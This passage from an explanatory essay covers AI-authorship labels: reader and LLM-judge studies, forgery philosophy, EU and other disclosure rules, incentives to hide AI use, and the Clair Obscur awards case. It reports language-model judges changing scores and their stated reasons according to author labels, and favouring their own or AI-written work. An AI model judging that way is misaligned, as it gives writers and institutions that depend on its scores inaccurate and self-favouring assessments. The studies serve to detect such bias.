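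The explanations that models give do not protect against this bias. In a second study, Haverals and Martin had fourteen models judge Queneau's exercises against versions written by each of the fourteen, once with correct labels and once with swapped ones. In 32.5% of the 5,846 pairs of judgments, swapping the labels changed the model's choice, and its reasons changed too. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented alien vocabulary under the human label and dismissed the same words as excessive under the AI label. When both of a model's explanations cited how well a text followed the rules of its style, the argument favored the other text after the swap 30% of the time. Arguments about clarity did so only 9% of the time, perhaps because the label doesn't change how hard a passage is to read.

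Haverals and Martin caution that the models wrote their reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not show what drove the choice. No one asked the human participants for reasons, so the study provides no evidence that people praise and fault the same feature in this way.

Newer models seem much less sensitive, though the tests differ. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to mark documents out of 10, changing only a filename such as "Document_from_Sergey" or "Document_from_ChatGPT". On 90 AI-written texts, all three gave marks 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename named an AI than when it named a person. On four documents Popov wrote himself, Sonnet's marks were higher on average when the filename named an AI.

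A label effect of a tenth of a point can matter even though a single mark often differs from the model's own average by more than that, because averaging repeated marks reduces the random variation but not a consistent label effect. Popov also found that the effect depended heavily on the document. For one text, Sonnet's average marks under different filenames differed by as much as 0.85 points, which could easily decide between two close entries in a competition.

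A label can shift ratings without naming anyone. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. Scores were 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the label read "your own selection" than when it read "another language model", regardless of who had made the selection. In the study of fallacies, by contrast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were stable across labels, so a model's susceptibility to labels on one task does not reliably predict its susceptibility on another.

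Popov suggests removing names and filenames before scoring. That removes the label effect, but not the model's own preferences. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) gave human readers and one AI judge 200 unlabelled stories, half from a Reddit writing forum and half by five recent models. People's ratings of the two sets differed significantly on only two of eleven qualities, both in the AI stories' favour. The AI judge scored the AI stories higher on all eleven, and gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity. Its ratings of how surprising the human stories were had almost no relation to people's ratings (a correlation of 0.01).

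These results suggest that AI judges give writers a bad incentive to hide their use of AI. A writer who admits to using it may lose marks, while one who uses it without saying so may gain them. The studies used different judges and tasks, so nobody has shown both effects in one system. Anyone scoring writing with a model should still hide who or what wrote each piece and check a sample of the scores against human readers' scores.

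### Forgeries and originals

The case for preferring human authors draws on an argument older than AI. In 1979 the philosopher Denis Dutton, in *Artistic Crimes*, asked why people reject a painting they have admired for years when they learn that it is a forgery, even though it looks the same as before. He imagined a listener, Smith, who is dazzled by a recording of Liszt's piano studies but loses his enthusiasm when a friend tells him that the pianist played slowly and an engineer sped up the tape.

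Dutton thought Smith was right. He argued that any work of art is the result of a performance, something a person did within certain limits, and that nobody can tell whether a performance succeeds without some idea of what it was. For example, fifteenth-century Italian painters had to give the Madonna a red robe and a blue cloak. A viewer who knows this can see a pleasing harmony of colours as the solution to a problem. On this view, a forgery is wrong because it misrepresents an achievement, whether or not it is ugly.

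Arthur Koestler and Alfred Lessing had argued that a work's origin is irrelevant to its aesthetic merit if nobody can see or hear a difference. Koestler thought a buyer who insists on the original over an indistinguishable reproduction was confused or a snob. Dutton replied that nobody, except perhaps an infant, experiences art as pure surface. He borrowed an example from John Dewey, in which an object people had taken for a primitive artifact turns out to be a natural accident. They can still call it "angular" or "fragile", but "witty" and "economical" no longer make sense, because people use those words to credit a maker.

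Dutton's own main example shows why distortion can't be ruled out either. In 1937 an eminent critic hailed *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* as Vermeer's masterpiece, but the forger Han van Meegeren had painted it. Besides admiring a seventeenth-century achievement that hadn't taken place, the critic praised the colours and the depth of feeling. It's hard to believe he would have found as much of either in a picture signed by van Meegeren.

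A more uncomfortable objection to treating authorship as part of a work's value is that a reader who marks down stories credited to women could use the same defence. Dutton's account offers a way to tell the cases apart. He thought some decent stanzas by Keats would need no great reappraisal if they turned out to be by Shelley, because the achievement would be much the same. By that standard, a woman's name gives no reason to mark a story down, but swapping a person for a machine does change what somebody had to do to produce the work.

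Dutton's argument gives readers a reason to want to know who the author is, but it doesn't follow that the AI's work deserves a lower rating. Dutton allowed that the engineer's achievement might be admirable too, different in kind from the pianist's but not inferior. Justifying a lower rating takes a further reason, something like Kendall Walton's remark, which Dutton quotes, that making the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for an all-powerful God, since "the result is too easy to be impressive." Todasco and Cesare's readers, who assumed that Claude had spent far less time on a story than a person would have, may have reasoned similarly.

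Recent philosophers disagree about how much AI lacks as a creator. *Artificial Creativity and the Incomplete Aesthetic Experience* argues that AI pictures lack an intentional relation and so offer an incomplete experience. That would make lower ratings correct. Moruzzi, in *Big Tech is wrong*, bases authorship on agency, responsibility and expression, which she thinks today's systems don't have. Vlaad (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, holds that an AI-generated text has a curator instead of an author, and gains literary meaning only through an author whom readers postulate. If so, an AI credit might spoil a story by making that author harder to imagine. By contrast, Helliwell (2026), in *Can AI Create with flair?*, argues that AI can have flair, the ingredient of creativity that the philosopher Berys Gaut had said it lacks.

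These arguments concern work that AI really made. In many label-swap experiments, however, a person wrote the story. Raj and colleagues, for example, credited prize-winning human stories to an AI. By Dutton's standard, the readers had been misinformed about an achievement, and rating the stories lower was a sensible response to false information.

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people think about art as Dutton did. In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) ran five experiments in which participants read about an original object and its duplicate and judged their value. Participants valued originals partly as a unique creative act, which is close to Dutton's idea of performance, and partly for the artist's physical contact with the object. Only the creative act applies to fiction, since readers get copies the author never touched.

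Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020), in *The Vanity of Small Differences*, object that Newman and Bloom asked about money. People may put a high price on an original because they know other buyers will, without thinking it is better art. The three researchers asked 286 visitors to a Grayson Perry exhibition to rate the artistic quality of his tapestries, which a factory had woven from his computer files. Visitors who felt that the tapestries contained something of Perry's essence also rated them higher. That partly answers the objection, but the result is a correlation, and people who loved the tapestries may have been more willing to talk about essence. Evidence that people value human origins doesn't show that they should, though it does make it harder to treat every lower rating as a mistake.

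### Checking what readers report

To separate distortion from a preference for human authors, a researcher could ask readers about features of the text that can be checked. If readers who see an AI credit get those features wrong, the label has distorted their view of the text. If they describe the text as accurately as everyone else and still rate it lower, they prefer human authors. This test works better for some of the common rating questions than for others.

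Researchers could check whether readers rate a story's predictability accurately by stopping it halfway, asking everyone to guess the ending, and then letting them finish and rate it. Suppose 30% of readers guess correctly both when the story is credited to a person and when it is credited to AI, but those who see the AI credit call it more predictable. They would be misreporting how predictable it was. The label might also change the guesses themselves, as it seems to have done in Abel and Johnson's experiment, and a plot twist could then really be more predictable to readers who saw the AI credit.

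Nobody can tell from the text how much a reader enjoyed a story. If knowing that an AI wrote it spoils the reader's enjoyment, a low enjoyment rating is accurate. The rating would be inaccurate only if the reader enjoyed the story and marked it down anyway, as some Steam reviewers do to games on principle.

A buyer can find a human-written story more "worth paying for" without making an error, because the phrase doesn't describe the text and the buyer may want to support writers or may value the human achievement. However, Abel and Johnson's readers who said they would pay more for a person's work bid about the same for human and AI work. The buyer is mistaken only if the lower price rests on a false belief about the text, for example that the characters are flat when the same characters seemed lively under a human name.

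Words such as "authentic" can describe the prose or, like Dewey's "witty", credit its maker. A reader who uses "authentic" in the second sense should change the rating when the author changes. This complicates the explanation that Raj and colleagues favour, because a drop in perceived authenticity might be a misreading of the prose or a correct inference from the stated authorship.

Existing results give only hints. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, the AI credit clearly lowered ratings of how authentic the narrator sounded but made no clear difference to ratings of how nuanced the characters were. This is roughly what we would expect from preference, although the margins of error overlap. Marco and colleagues' students, however, rated human-written synopses as less readable when they believed an AI had written everything. That looks like distortion, but the groups were small. Preference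 probably accounts for a good part of the drop in ratings of fiction. A proper test would need about 1,600 readers per group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in their reports of the text.

Whether the preference is a bias affects what a label does for readers. If the label distorts their judgment, it can mislead them even when it is true. Someone who reads "written by AI" above a sound health story may see faults in the argument that aren't there, and Chu and Liu found that the AI label made readers argue more with such stories. If readers instead care who made a work, the label tells them something they want to know before spending money or time on it, and leaving it off withholds that information. Putting a false human name on the work would also misrepresent the achievement, as a forgery does.

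The same reader can be biased in judging a text's quality and also have a reasonable preference for human authors, so it matters when they see the label. Judges in a story competition are supposed to assess the text, so it makes sense for them to score the entries before learning who wrote them. Someone buying a novel is also choosing whose work to read, and needs to know who wrote it before paying.

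## 2024–2026: labelling rules and what an honest label should say

The law seldom requires anyone to tell a novel's buyer that AI was involved. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires a visible label on AI text only when its purpose is to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as a council decision or a storm warning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give "AI-generated fantasy novels" as an example of text outside this rule.

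The rule is narrow because it is meant to reduce deception, impersonation, misinformation and fraud. A reader's preference for human authors is a separate interest. The guidelines are the most detailed official account of what the Act requires, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Article 50 puts most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider, the company that offers an AI system under its own name, must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI and must put machine-readable marks in whatever the system generates. A deployer, anyone who uses the system professionally, must visibly label deep fakes and certain texts. A deep fake is an AI-generated or AI-altered picture, recording or video that resembles real or plausible people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic.

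| What the audience meets | What the EU requires them to see |
|---|---|
| A novel written by AI | Nothing |
| An invented forest or castle that AI made for a game | Nothing |
| An AI voice for a fictional game character | Nothing, unless it deceives people about who is speaking |
| An AI character in a single-player game | Nothing, if it is obvious to every player that no person is replying |
| A realistic AI simulation of a real person in a game | A disclosure that doesn't spoil the game |
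| An AI-written health article that nobody reviewed | A clear label when they first see it |

The fifth row shows the lighter duty for artistic work. The maker of a deep fake that is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work still has to disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't hamper people's enjoyment. The Commission leaves the method to case-by-case judgment. The audience must be able to tell that the work is fiction, so a realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product doesn't qualify for the lighter duty.

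Chatbots' prose must carry the hidden marks too, but this doesn't fill the gap for novels. The duty falls on the company behind the chatbot, the European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the marks, and readers have to use a detection tool to find them. Corrected grammar and AI translations don't need marks, but a rewrite that changes a text's style and meaning does. The provider may also leave out the marks on content that a game generates on the spot and doesn't store, if marking isn't technically feasible and players know that the content comes from AI.

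The marks are also the only part of Article 50 whose date changed, as Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August got until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Article 50 therefore applies in full from 2 December 2026.

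Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is whichever is lower, so a studio with a turnover of €400,000 could pay at most €12,000.

EU consumer law separately bans misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. The Commission mentions this ban in connection with AI-based services such as companion apps. A buyer who felt cheated by an AI-written novel would have to persuade a court that human authorship is a main characteristic of a novel, which is an open question.

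### Other countries and other shops

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video. They combine visible labels with hidden ones in the file, and people who post AI content online must declare it. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI products or services to tell users in advance that they use generative AI, and it has a lighter duty for artistic work, much like the EU's. In games, it applies most clearly to characters whose replies are generated during play.

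The most relevant US rules cover only parts of the subject. California's AI Transparency Act covers pictures, video and sound but not text, and exempts services that offer only games, films or similar entertainment not made by users. The US Copyright Office requires people registering a work to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial. The office uses this disclosure to determine what the applicant can claim, and book buyers are unlikely to see it.

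Shops have gone further than most of these laws in some respects. Steam's notice covers AI writing and art that players see, which EU rules mostly don't cover. Amazon also asks authors about AI, but as Reimers and Waldfogel noted, it doesn't pass the answer on to customers. Under Amazon's self-publishing rules, text that an AI produced counts as AI-generated even after heavy editing, but authors who wrote the text themselves and used AI to polish it don't have to report that.

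The rules also differ on particular uses of AI. For example, Amazon and Steam both ask about AI translations, but the EU exempts them from marking, so an author could truthfully answer "yes" to Amazon about a book that needs no mark under EU rules.

The indie games shop itch.io has a searchable "AI Generated" tag, according to Stuff. Steam shows an AI notice but doesn't let shoppers filter by it. Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, which runs a competing store, thinks Steam should drop its notice, and in late 2025 he asked why shops shouldn't also make developers disclose their shampoo brand.

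Sweeney's shampoo joke rests on the argument that AI will soon be involved in making nearly every game, so players would learn nothing from a yes-or-no notice. This is a fair objection to that kind of notice but a poor one to disclosure in general. Shampoo has no effect on a game and hardly anyone chooses games by it, whereas most of the players Quantic Foundry surveyed disliked AI art, music and dialogue. If every studio used AI for something, players who care would need to know what it was used for. Sweeney also has a commercial interest here, since Epic sells tools to developers as well as games to players.

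### When silence pays

A maker who discloses AI use bears any penalty the label brings, while one who stays silent may avoid that penalty and can even gain if shoppers move from labelled to unlabelled work.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants to test how disclosing AI use affects trust. Disclosure lowered trust in every experiment, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Disclosure also lowered trust among frequent AI users.

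Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use, for instance after running a detector, than when people disclosed it themselves. Schilke and Reimann conclude in their own account, the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), that being upfront "may ultimately be a better policy".

Whether disclosing AI use is the better choice depends on the chance of exposure, which the experiments don't measure. They compare people who disclosed with people whom others had exposed, but many who stay silent are never exposed. The experiments also concern trust in people at work. A reader might trust a novelist less and enjoy the novel just as much, though the loss of trust could easily matter when the next book comes out.

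The reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers. Call the certain loss from a label *D*, the loss from exposure *E*, and the chance of exposure *q*. Silence costs *q* × *E* on average, so it pays whenever

*q* × *E* < *D*

Take two writers who have each used AI to draft a book. All the figures are invented.

| | Newcomer with a pen name | Established novelist |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit without a label | $1,000 | $10,000 |
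| Loss from the label (10%) | $100 | $1,000 |
| Loss on this book if exposed (half) | $500 | $5,000 |
| Loss on other books if exposed | $0 | $15,000 |
| Chance of exposure at which silence stops paying | 20% | 5% |

If the chance of exposure is 8%, silence costs the newcomer $40 on average and a label costs $100. Silence costs the novelist $1,600 on average and a label costs $1,000, so only the novelist saves money by labelling. The novelist probably also faces a higher chance of exposure, because more readers might notice. The newcomer can drop the pen name and start again.

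A shop could change the newcomer's answer by raising the penalty for being caught. With an 8% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $1,250. The book earns less than that, so removing it wouldn't be enough, but closing the author's account might be. The shop could also try to catch more people, and Schilke and Reimann suggest that detectors could help enforce a mandatory policy. But if a detector wrongly flags 1% of human writing, a shop with 10,000 human-written books would accuse 100 honest authors. Stuff reports that false suspicions of AI art have already led to cancellations and wrongful accusations in games.

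The 10% loss from the label is the weakest figure in the table because nobody has measured it for a book or a game. Abel and Johnson found no clear drop in what readers would pay. Burton found 53% fewer reviews for games with AI notices, but budgets probably explain much of that gap. If the true loss is close to zero, makers lose little by disclosing AI use and stay silent mostly out of fear, but if it is anywhere near half, few newcomers would volunteer a label.

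The calculation also leaves out the chance of exposure years later. A published text stays available while detection improves, and some of the fan fiction that fans searched for traces of Claude was old. A writer estimating *q* today may therefore set it too low. The calculation also counts only the maker's money, but readers who want to know who wrote a book have the same claim to the truth whether or not the author would be caught hiding it.

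### Clair Obscur and the Indie Game Awards

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a popular role-playing game by Sandfall Interactive, is an example of what can happen when AI use is exposed. Within days of its release in April 2025, players spotted textures (the images that cover surfaces in a game) that looked AI-generated. The studio soon replaced them, describing one in its patch notes as a placeholder. The Indie Game Awards named the game Game of the Year and Best Debut Game on 18 December, then withdrew both awards within days, as reported in PC Gamer's *Indie Game Awards pulls two awards from Clair Obscur*. The awards went to *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed* instead.

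The organisers had a rule against generative AI. They said a studio representative had agreed, when submitting the game, that none was used in its development, but that the studio confirmed on the day of the ceremony that it had used some. GamesBeat reports that the textures still counted, even though the studio had replaced them within five days.

Sandfall told the Spanish newspaper El País that some team members had briefly tried AI tools in 2022 to make temporary textures, and that it had always intended to release the game with the correct ones, according to GamingBolt's *Clair Obscur*. The game's director, Guillaume Broche, said the team had disliked the tools and that "everything in the game is human-made", according to Push Square's *Everything Will Be Made by Humans* (2025). One of the studio's founders had earlier told El País that it used "some AI, but not much", in an interview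 that PC Gamer dates to June and Wccftech's *Clair Obscur* to July.

Both sides could be describing the same facts. The awards asked about development, and the studio's later statements are about the finished game. A team can use AI during development and ship a game with none of it, and this team nearly did. Someone answering "no" on a form might be thinking only of the finished game. The answer would still be false, but the dispute would have been much smaller if the studio had written "AI placeholders, since replaced" when it submitted the game.

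The discovery of AI textures doesn't seem to have hurt the game's standing much. In February 2026 it won Game of the Year and a prize for art direction at the D.I.C.E. Awards (Crecente, 2026, *Clair Obscur*). By then it had 334 Game of the Year awards, more than any game except *Elden Ring*, according to Epic Games Store's *Clair Obscur closes in on Game of the Year historic record*. This is a single case, and a mild one, since the game was well loved and players found only a few stray textures. It suggests that the reaction depends on how much AI people find and how much goodwill the maker has. It also suggests that AI use in anything popular is likely to be discovered, since players found the textures within days.

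### Whether some authors pay more

A disclosure rule that applies equally to everyone would still be unfair if the label penalty fell harder on some authors than on others. To test whether it does, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, showed 1,970 people the same human-written news article about health. They varied the author's photo, name, pronouns and biography to suggest that the author was Asian, Black or white, and a man, a woman or non-binary. Half the readers also saw a line stating that the author had written the article with assistance from AI tools. Each person saw one of the eighteen resulting versions.

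The AI line lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale (*p* = 0.021). The penalty didn't differ significantly by the author's race or gender. Cheong and colleagues tried to hide the study's purpose, and only 1.1% of participants guessed that it was about demographic bias, so politeness towards minority authors is unlikely to explain the result.

But the study could have detected only very large differences. Going by the *p*-value, the penalties for Black and white authors would have had to differ by about twice the average penalty to reach significance. One group's penalty could have been double the other's and the difference would not have been significant. The result does make it unlikely that the whole penalty falls on one group and is several times the average there.

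The author biographies are another limitation. To make identities noticeable, the researchers gave authors expertise related to their identity, such as inclusive healthcare in Black communities, so readers may have been responding to that expertise as well as to race. The evidence also comes from one health article. Results could differ for fiction, where readers often care about whose experience they are reading.

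Cheong and colleagues also had two small AI models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rate the article 1,260 times each. Disclosing AI help lowered ratings by 0.11 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 with Qwen. Unlike the human raters, the models favoured some groups when no AI help was disclosed. GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors 0.14 points above Asian authors, and Qwen rated women 0.13 above men. These gaps largely disappeared with disclosure, so disclosure lowered ratings more for Black authors than for Asian authors with GPT-4o-mini, and more for women than for men with Qwen. Newer models may not behave like this, but an institution that scores writing by machine should check before it asks writers to disclose AI help.

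### What AI did

An honest label has to specify whether it describes the finished work or its development. Steam's narrowed question covers what players see or hear, while the Indie Game Awards asked about all of development. Either could be reasonable. The finished work seems more relevant to buyers because it is what they are paying for, though someone who objects to AI replacing artists will want to know about development too. A label can cover both if it lists them separately.

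A label that names the tasks AI was used for is probably better than a general statement that a work "uses AI". Quantic Foundry's respondents were far more hostile to AI art and dialogue than to AI that adjusts difficulty, and players can't tell from a general notice which kind a game uses. No experiment has compared the two wordings for games, so whether a detailed notice would reduce the penalty is a guess.

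For writing, the evidence suggests that disclosing only limited AI use may not spare makers a penalty. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even with gentler disclosures, such as a statement that AI had only proofread the work. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found an "AI penalty" both for communication that AI had assisted and for communication it had wholly created. In the study by Li and colleagues, readers who knew that a writer had used ChatGPT only for editing credited that writer with less ownership of the text than writers who had used no AI (*p* = 0.016).

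Nakano and colleagues found that readers thought less of an author as the stated share of AI text rose, so a writer who used AI for 10% of a text has a reason to give the figure. But AI's share of the work is hard to measure. An AI might suggest a novel's whole plot and write none of its sentences, or write a third of the sentences from the author's detailed notes. "AI drafted the battle scenes from the author's outline" seems more informative than "30% AI" and is easier to check against the author's drafts, though no experiment supports this judgment about clarity.

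### Who checked it

Under EU law, an AI-written article on a matter of public interest needs no label if a qualified person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least include checking the facts, so correcting the grammar isn't enough.

That makes sense for an article about storm damage, where readers mostly want the facts to be right, but much less sense for a novel. An editor who approves an AI's story hasn't changed who wrote it, and readers who care about the author's achievement will still want to know that an AI did. Mentioning a reviewer also doesn't seem to reassure people much. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, disclosures that a human had reviewed the AI's work still lowered trust. "Checked by our editor" is useful information about quality, and a label should include it in addition to the statement about authorship.

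A game's label might read: "AI generated the voices of minor characters. People wrote the script and drew the art. Our audio director checked every line." The studio can know whether each sentence is true, and an outsider could in principle verify it.

### When to tell people

The evidence best supports telling people about AI use before they pay. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) reports preliminary results from an experiment with 997 people. Crediting an AI in the byline, alone or with a human, didn't significantly change how credible, readable or useful a news article seemed compared with a human byline. When readers learned only later that AI use had been concealed, they found both the article and its source less credible.

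The late condition combined late disclosure with concealment, so it doesn't show that an honest note on a novel's last page would do any harm. It also tested news rather than fiction. For fiction, the sixteen experiments by Raj and colleagues showed clearly that an AI credit seen before reading lowers ratings, so an early label would probably do the same. The argument for putting the label on the shop page is that this is the last point where it can help people decide whether to buy.

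A label also has to be noticeable. In the study by Cheong and colleagues, 78.8% of participants correctly recalled whether the article carried an AI disclosure. Someone guessing would be right half the time, so quite a few people probably hadn't taken it in. For required labels, the EU sensibly doesn't count a disclosure that people can easily overlook, such as one that appears only in a manual, a buried menu or the terms of use.

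### What no label means

If readers assume unlabelled work is human-made, labelling only some AI work can mislead them more than labelling none. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Li and colleagues' raters seemed to assume a human author in 2024, but people in the 2026 study of fallacies were about as strict with unlabelled comments as with AI-labelled ones.

Another approach is to certify human authorship instead of labelling AI use. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. Authors declare that a person wrote the book, apart from minor uses of AI such as spelling checks, and can then display a logo that readers can look up in a public register. This fits writers' incentives better than an AI label does, because those who used no AI have good reason to apply, though it doesn't require anyone who did use AI to disclose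 it.

The certificate's weakness is that it rests on the author's word, and dishonest authors have the same reason to apply. Its reliability therefore depends on the penalty for lying, which raises the problem of the newcomer's calculation again. It is also uncertain whether readers would respond to the certificate. Li and colleagues' result suggests that it might add little where people already assume a human author, and the study of fallacies suggests that it could add a good deal where they don't. An experiment could show readers the same story with a certificate, with an AI label or with neither, and it would be worth repeating every year or two.

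A shop can avoid the ambiguity of a missing AI label by asking every seller the same question and showing buyers every answer, including "no AI" and "not stated". Steam asks every seller but displays a notice only for "yes", so a shopper who sees no notice can't tell whether the seller truthfully answered "no", lied, or put the game on sale before Steam began asking. Showing the "no" wouldn't stop sellers from lying, but a specific false statement on the shop page under the maker's name is easier to act on than a missing notice.
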